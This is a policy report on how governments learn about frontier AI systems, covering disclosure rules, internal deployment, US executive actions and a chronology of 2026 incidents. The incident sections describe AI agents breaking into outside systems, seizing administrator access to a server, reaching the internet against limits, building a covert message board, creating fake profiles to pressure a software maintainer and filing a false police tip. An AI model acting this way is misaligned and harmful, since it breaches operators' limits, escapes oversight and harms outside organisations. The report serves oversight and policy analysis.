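# Government Visibility into Frontier AI: Reporting Channels That Do Not Depend on Company Goodwill

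## What governments can and cannot see

Government visibility into frontier AI means that governments have up-to-date, checkable knowledge of the most advanced AI systems: which ones exist, what they can do, how people use them and what has gone wrong. Governments get most of this knowledge from frontier developers, the companies that train these systems, and they get much of it only because a company chose to share it.

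Once a developer puts a model on the market, outsiders can learn about it without asking the developer, through customer complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis. These sources are missing when only the developer's own staff can use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes information about such models as flowing one way, out of the company, and only when the company chooses to release it. That is nearly right, though employees sometimes talk and a very large data centre is hard to hide. Most of what the public hears about internal use comes from executives' remarks and company posts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. By mid-2026, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, Anthropic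 was saying that AI wrote more than 80% of its production code. An official reading both figures cannot tell whether they measure the same thing.

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before announcing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. The America First Policy Institute estimates that the unreleased models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public ones. It also says the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up, because the company has never released a model.

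A model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and give them permissions no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. The work these models do also shapes the next generation of public models.

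### Channels, sharing and internal deployment

A reporting channel is a fixed route for sending specified information to a named public body at set times or after set events. Voluntary sharing means that a company gives a government information without a legal duty to do so, and can stop. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) distinguish voluntary sharing based on promises to outsiders, such as the commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023, from sharing based only on a company's own safety policy. They found that information tended to come late in both cases. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, until August.

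Voluntary sharing can still give outsiders extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. But each company could have dropped out partway without the public finding out.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Researchers define its scope differently. Kwon and Casper count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Delaney and colleagues also count internal versions of released models if those versions have stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does AI research,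 generates training data or maintains core infrastructure for its developer, even if the public can buy it too. Under the narrowest definition, a model that rewrites its developer's training code stops counting as internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even though it still does the same work.

### What a government might want to know

Some of the useful facts exist before a model does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could tell its home government ahead of a large training run:

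- when training will start and end
- how much computation it will take
- what kinds of data go in
- how capable the company expects the model to be
- where the computing cluster stands, who owns it and how large it is
- how the company will secure the run, and who will test the result

Computation also matters legally, because many rules apply above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation such as 10^26 operations. Officials can also check the items against one another, because scaling laws, the observed regularities that link computation and data to performance, imply that duration, computation, data and expected capability should roughly fit together. If a company forecasts a modest model from an enormous run, an official can ask why. Companies regard much of this information as commercially sensitive, since dates and computing budgets give competitors clues to release plans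 and costs. Belfield answers that companies already hold all of it and can give the full version to a government while publishing less.

After training, the most relevant information concerns capabilities, internal use and safeguards. From a long table of possible disclosures, Charnock and colleagues picked four that they think would inform outsiders well without burdening the company much. These are which safeguards cover internal models; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it will respond to them; how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking; and what share of changes to the company's training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last bears directly on research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do with little human direction.

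Another category of information is what happens when models are used. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report deaths, serious injuries, damage to infrastructure and security breaches, along with near misses, which are events that caused no reportable harm but foreseeably could have. It also proposes that governments learn how widely a model is used, in which fields and for which tasks, and how that use is changing. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses.

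Disclosure alone may not be enough to show governments how far AI research is being automated. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, concedes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how much AI is speeding up its own development and lack reliable ways to measure it. It argues that testing models only at release may reveal too little, and that voluntary commitments alone are not enough. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since the proposal also asks Congress to override state laws on these risks, but a developer gains little by overstating how poorly informed its regulators are.

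### Three gaps in the rules

Several laws and bills of 2025 tried to cover internal models. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps, which they trace to product regulation's usual assumption that a company first develops a product and then sells it.

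One gap is that a rule's scope may be unclear. A rule may exempt research without settling whether a model that writes code for its successor is still research or already in service. It may also define deployment as release to others, which would exclude internal use. The California and New York laws do mention internal use, but one of their duties depends on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines the word. A regulator could instead look at what a system does, such as whether it interacts with sensitive infrastructure, but would then have to rely on the company's own account. A numerical threshold, such as the total computation used to run the model, is easier to verify but may track risk poorly. Kwon and Casper do not choose between these approaches.

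Governments can also miss changes made after a one-off assessment. Public products are released in versions because customers want stability, but a company can train an internal model on new company data every day, give it new tools, combine it with other models and split it into variants. If a company assesses a model in January and adjusts it throughout February, the model may be far more capable by March, even though no single adjustment seemed big enough to report. Under most of these rules, the company itself judges what is big enough. Quarterly filings help only partly, because the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement would fit between two filings.

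A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under a rule, then compels disclosure, then judges compliance. The most important gap in visibility concerns internal models, because the regulator needs to know their training computation, capabilities and uses to establish whether a rule applies, but cannot demand those facts until it has done so. The Senate bill would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model itself, but the department must first know which companies to ask. A company could breach the bill's duty to take part and run a very capable system for years without the department knowing, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

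How much governments can see varies by jurisdiction and industry. New York's law requires large developers to register, which tells the state who they are but not what systems they are running. Most of the leading companies are already well known, so the missing information about them concerns particular systems. Regulators in some other industries do not have this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at reactors with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people. Kwon and Casper's evidence is the wording of the rules, one of which had become law only the month before. It shows what a company could lawfully withhold, but not how much companies actually withhold.

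### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors, some of them then at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the four main ways for governments to get this information, which it called regulatory visibility. Governments could give companies a framework for voluntary disclosure, or make disclosure compulsory, as securities law does for company accounts. They could also audit developers, directly or through third parties, and protect employees who report dangers. These routes were meant to work together. The paper also warned that governments must guard the secrets they collect, and so should ask only for what they clearly need.

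A year later, Kolt and colleagues described how the first two routes might work in practice. On their voluntary path, a developer would tell governments about its training methods and planned models but tell competitors only about risks and safeguards, with the company's name removed where the information was embarrassing. Companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The regulatory path would include funding for governments to hire people who can understand the reports, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and safe harbours. A safe harbour is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a truthful or prompt report to punish whoever made it.

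Legislators have since gone further than the reporting schemes in either paper. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 for a new regulator that could block dangerous models.

### Six questions for any reporting channel

Reporting channels differ in ways that their names conceal, and six questions bring most of the differences out.

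- **Who reports?** Laws pick out frontier developers by computing power, revenue or both. A duty that begins with a product launch misses a company that has no products.
- **What do they report?** A company can send a summary of its risk assessment or the test results underneath. Officials can reanalyse only the results.
- **When?** A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while a duty that follows a change catches sudden jumps but relies on the company to notice them. Charnock and colleagues would combine the two, with a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.
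- **To whom?** Kolt and colleagues want a recipient that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay independent. They doubt that one agency will suit every kind of information.
- **With what protection?** Companies worry about trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits, and employees about their careers.
- **How does anyone check it?** Without access to the models and the systems around them, outsiders can hardly confirm a report, as Charnock and colleagues admit. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That works only if the truth has some other way of coming out.

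A legal duty secures a minimum of disclosure from reluctant companies as well as willing ones, and it remains in force when management changes. But it may make companies guarded about everything above that minimum. Kolt and colleagues fear that a duty to disclose safety tests will deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in pressure to publish details of internal governance. Kwon and Casper are more hopeful, and suggest that penalties can enforce the minimum while incentives encourage companies to share more. None of them measures the effect in AI companies, and the nearest evidence comes from aviation and cybersecurity. Voluntary sharing doesn't guarantee frankness either. METR wrote that its need for good relations with the four companies affected how it designed its exercise and how hard it pushed back when they wanted something removed.

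## How the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Between July and October 2026 the public learned that AI agents from several frontier developers had broken into other organisations' computers, flooded a website with messages and sent bogus forms to public authorities. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In October the US government named such events "control incidents". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and in doing so breaches limits its operator set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

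Most of these agents were in training or testing at the time, the stages governments can see least. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September, no general US law required companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour unless it had already caused concrete harm. The incidents therefore give some idea of what companies do when disclosure is largely voluntary.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

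Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its own monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week. The company had reviewed more than 17,000 logged events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

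The models were OpenAI's. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. On 17 July, after learning of the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, a security alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators then found login credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

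In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate but incomplete. The break-in had already been public for five days, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out, and the alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the break-in, although Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI server name.

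OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and reported the flaw to the maker of the server's software the next day. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

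OpenAI's explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is that knowledge of the message board and why it mattered had not reached the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Governments learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement, and from OpenAI, which notified EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* mentions OpenAI's notice but does not give its date. California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

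### Anthropic checks its records, and a British test goes wrong

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its records. Anthropic wrote that it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude may have reached the internet. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems, with the earliest incidents dating to April.

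Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation with no connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search brought the total to four by September. Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

That account leaves open whether anyone had noticed anything before 23 July. On 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether staff at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside firm, had seen unexpected network traffic. Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The office repeated it in a follow-up letter and also asked who was responsible for reviewing the logs.

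One case came to light through a government's own testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, revealed on 4 August that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst episode, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer. OpenAI counts 19 events in the same tests, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models.

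The institute learned this from its own tests, without needing a company to report it. But those tests also created the opportunity for the behavior, because the institute had turned on live internet access and switched off the models' filters against hacking to measure their full capabilities. A government evaluator also sees only what a model does in the evaluator's own tests, and the breach of Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's tests.

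### The wiki OpenAI kept quiet about

A group of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that it had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using the site in the spring. On 5 September the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

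This time, OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report recounted in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the leadership had reportedly known for weeks. In its defence, OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not have covered these events either.

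OpenAI published its promised criteria for disclosure on 16 September, along with six new cases. Under these criteria, it reports unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident can qualify without having harmed anyone, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI still decides what to publish, and Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, welcomed the step but called the process "internal and voluntary".

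By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four most recently disclosed cases all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical. In one of these, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission from the website of a government that OpenAI did not name. In a less serious case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

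### An email to a public inbox

The case that most angered a government involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. The fullest chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

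OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. On 1 September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The security team's record does not prove that Altman knew about it by then.

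On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It said one of its models had used the flaw, offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. But it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody saw the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, staff spent the next few days confirming the flaw and told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

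The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion in New York on 23 September. He had told Altman that OpenAI took "way too long" and that how it notified the government was "unacceptable". OpenAI replied that its models had taken unintended actions while looking up answers, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Albanese also wanted investigators to establish why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

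### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic had meanwhile widened its search from incidents as serious as those of the summer to milder ones, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. On 9 October it published the results, which included two incidents involving public authorities that later identified themselves.

The US State Department confirmed that a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through its website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May and 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, probably by mistake, since Hoefer also says the applications ran from May to August. Anthropic found the cases in late September and contacted the State Department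 on 8 October.

The other authority was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a web page asking for information about an unsolved murder. It submitted an invented claim that someone matching the description had been in the area. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It said the model seemed to have been producing example text for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone.

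Anthropic's report named none of the outside organizations because some asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The company described the real-world impact as minimal. The police objected to a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A new White House task force, which Anthropic briefed on 9 October, said that notifying affected parties was "not optional".

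### The dates side by side

All dates in the table are in 2026, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time. "To detect" is the time from the event until the company discovered it, and "to tell" is the time from that discovery until the affected party was first notified.

| Incident | Event | Company detects it | Affected party hears from company | A government hears | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
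| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link made 20 July | 20 July; it had already found the intrusion | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU authorities, date unknown, from OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days to detect, less than 1 to tell |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia 10 September, prime minister's office 19 September | 24 September (23 September in New York) | About 54 days to detect, 29 to tell |
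| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August, days unknown | Late September, day unknown | 8 October | State Department 8 October, White House 9 October | 9 October | 3 to 9 weeks to detect the August forms, 4 to 5 months for the May one; 1 to 2½ weeks to tell |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police 7 October, White House 9 October | 9 October | 72 days to detect, 9 to tell |
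| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | Unknown | Not applicable: the institute found it | Unknown | The institute is itself a government body; date unknown | 4 August | Unknown |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, days unknown | Unknown, reportedly weeks before September | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers | Unknown |

In the two cases with the most complete dates, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days for notice, and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic found the tip. Services Australia waited 83 days, about 54 of them before OpenAI found the breach. A rule requiring companies to give notice on the day of discovery would, if followed, have shortened the wait by nine days for the police and about four weeks for Services Australia.

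### Failing to detect and failing to report

A company that does not know about an incident needs different treatment from one that knows and stays silent. Deadlines and fines for late reports do little to help a company find incidents it has missed. They may even discourage it from looking, because if the deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches less has less to report. Companies detect more incidents when they keep full logs, watch agents as they run and regularly search old transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since cut their models off from the live internet during internal evaluations. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all its evaluations.

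When companies stay silent about incidents, the remedy is a reporting rule with a deadline, a named recipient and a clear definition of what must be reported. The wiki episode is the clearest example of such silence. OpenAI had the facts but decided that they did not fall into any category it had to disclose. Under a rule limited to security breaches or serious harm, it might have been right. Aviation regulators long ago faced the question of whether the law should also cover events that harmed nobody.

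OpenAI also failed to report for four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, and the government was partly responsible for the nine-day delay that followed. OpenAI chose a poor address for the email, but it could have reached the right people sooner if Australia had run a staffed contact point for AI incidents and told developers about it.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because it is not obvious when OpenAI "knew" about it. People inside the company saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but those with the authority to stop the tests did not understand what they were seeing. If a law sets a reporting deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, it has to specify whether an on-call engineer's awareness is enough. Otherwise, a company could postpone its duty to report by passing bad news up slowly. For the same reason, it matters whether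 anyone at Anthropic saw strange network traffic in April or May, which the company has not said. If someone did, part of what looks like a failure to detect was a failure to pass information on.

### How far goodwill went

GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reports brought none of the incidents to public notice, and most of what the public knows came from people who had no duty to disclose it.

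The developers deserve some credit for disclosing these incidents. OpenAI told Services Australia about a portal intrusion that Australia had not noticed. Anthropic told the authorities about the Philadelphia tip, which was sitting in a spam filter, and the incomplete visa form, which nobody at the State Department had to act on. It could probably have said nothing about either and never been found out. These disclosures count against the view that companies disclose only what others are about to reveal.

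Goodwill did not lead to an early search. Anthropic's agents had been getting into other organisations' systems since April, but the company began its review only after Hugging Face had gone public and OpenAI had acknowledged its role. Hugging Face had a security team able to catch the intruder and reconstruct what it did. A small business or a town council might not have noticed the intrusion, and the reviews that followed might have started much later. The disclosures of August to October also came while members of Congress were sending letters and reporters were looking for more cases, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies would behave without that scrutiny.

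The public list includes only incidents that a company admitted or someone else found. Nobody knows how many others there were, so nobody can calculate what share of incidents companies disclose. The wiki shows that at least one incident was withheld. According to Global News, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software service RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

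Companies' disclosures are also a poor basis for comparing them. Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, and Meta has disclosed that a model under evaluation got into Meta's own systems. OpenAI has disclosed many more incidents, which could mean that its agents misbehave more, that it searches harder or that it publishes more of what it finds. OpenAI warns that its reports are not evidence of how often misbehaviour happens.

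The known incidents are also disproportionately ones that left traces with outsiders, such as Hugging Face's logs or the wiki's edit history. If an agent tampers only with its developer's own systems, the developer holds all the evidence. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its internal servers from 26 June until the company took the server offline on 5 July. OpenAI described this episode on 26 August, as background to a break-in that was already widely known. If the agents had gone no further, hardly anyone outside the company would have had a reason to ask about it.

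## Voluntary access and disclosure in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate it, as Axios' *Scoop* on the White House's AI plans pointed out. Federal officials have instead asked developers for access and information, and the large developers have mostly agreed.

### The case for asking

Voluntary sharing can start quickly, while compulsory reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure has been slow to arrive. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule requiring such reports in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. The rule was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA and two other agencies published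 voluntary guidance on misbehaving AI agents three months after Hugging Face announced its break-in.

A company can also show officials a model long before release, and may learn more about the model's risks by doing so. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a chemical weapon has good reason to ask people who know how such weapons are made.

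Engineers may also speak more freely in a conversation than in a formal filing. A frank incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. NIST's slides for a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions for collective learning, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. In a continuing exchange, officials can ask about unusual events that do not yet qualify for a formal report.

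Informal arrangements also need no fixed definition of a dangerous model, because officials who work by agreement can ask about whichever model worries them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists the weaknesses of defining such models by a compute threshold: companies can plan training runs to stay below it, better algorithms achieve more with less compute, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without exceeding the threshold. De Mooy still wants a published threshold as a first screen.

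### CAISI's agreements

NIST, the US standards agency, has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to their major new models before and after public release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with the developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

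Outsiders can see some of the government's access to AI models before release, but little of what came of it. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Congress and the public cannot tell from either fact what officials found.

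CAISI had been publishing reports on some of its model assessments, but in June the administration reportedly told it to stop, according to De Mooy. The government can still learn from unpublished tests, so the instruction did not necessarily reduce its own visibility. But it made it harder for anyone else to judge whether the tests were finding problems and whether companies were fixing them.

### Executive Order 14409

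President Donald Trump made early access more formal on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but backed by substantial new institutions. Section 3 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the defence department's National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a system, and required them to consult NIST and several White House officials.

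Part of their job was to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
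- work with the government to choose those partners

Under the order, the 30 days run up to release to trusted partners, which may come before public release, the endpoint news reports often give. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered officials a single day would still be within the terms. The order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on how the government uses what it receives.

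All of this is optional for developers. Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump could not have gone much further alone, since an executive order can impose new duties and penalties only under powers Congress has already granted. De Mooy sees the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, as the remaining way to force companies to hand over models.

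The order selects models for their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology or because it was automating AI research. If a developer never plans to release a model, even to partners, there is no date from which to count back 30 days. The Congressional Research Service says there will also be gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive model details on federal computers would attract attackers.

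### A framework on paper that nobody could copy

On 4 August, three days after the 60-day deadline, officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration decided not to publish it. The companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but Axios learned that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document, which left the companies relying largely on memory to follow it.

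The order had called for a classified benchmark and a formal decision by the head of the NSA. But one person who spoke to Axios described the definition of a covered model as the government in effect telling developers that they would know when they were making one, "you know what I mean". Sources also said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. A loose definition does not go out of date, but this one is so loose that a company could in good faith leave out a heavily retrained version of an old model, and officials would have no text to cite in response.

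Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the administration wanted to protect national security, avoid outside comment or do something else. Some secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers prepare for it and might help attackers too. But De Mooy proposes that AI rules follow the model of export controls, which have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can work out their obligations.

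Smaller developers also disliked the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They had particular reason to care about how trusted partners were chosen. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had published no criteria for joining them.

The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The breach of Hugging Face happened at that stage and had been public for 19 days when the companies met.

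### The 19-day halt

The government's dealings with Anthropic in June suggest that voluntary review has limits. Officials placed the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before letting them return. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy, who groups it with a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy writes that the government relied on pressure, with no published criteria or timetable, and that companies probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Organisations that had built services on Anthropic's models lost a supplier without warning. TechTarget also questioned whether developers that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts would feel free to refuse a review.

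The government's case rests on national security. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspension as applying to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the June order says that such capabilities call for coordinated action across agencies. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the White House also contrasts its approach with what it calls the previous administration's top-down one and says it is working "hand-in-hand" with industry. The break-ins that came to light in July make the worry about hacking look well founded. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to officials' discretion. De Mooy would limit how long reviews can last, allow release when the time expires unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give written reasons, and let developers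 appeal.

Pressure of this kind can get officials access to a model they already know about. An export order can stop a company from supplying a model, but it cannot make the company disclose one that officials have never heard of, so it does little to reveal internal deployment. It could also make companies less open, because a company that fears losing 19 days of sales over an alarming test result has a reason to let officials test late and briefly. Executive Order 14409 permits both. It is unknown whether any developer has acted on this reasoning.

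### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control. It promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

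None of the four layers involves reporting to the government. Problems are reported to the company's own board, and a director who learns of a break-in has no duty under the Accord to tell the government. There is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

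The Accord is not a law and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law or regulation "over time".

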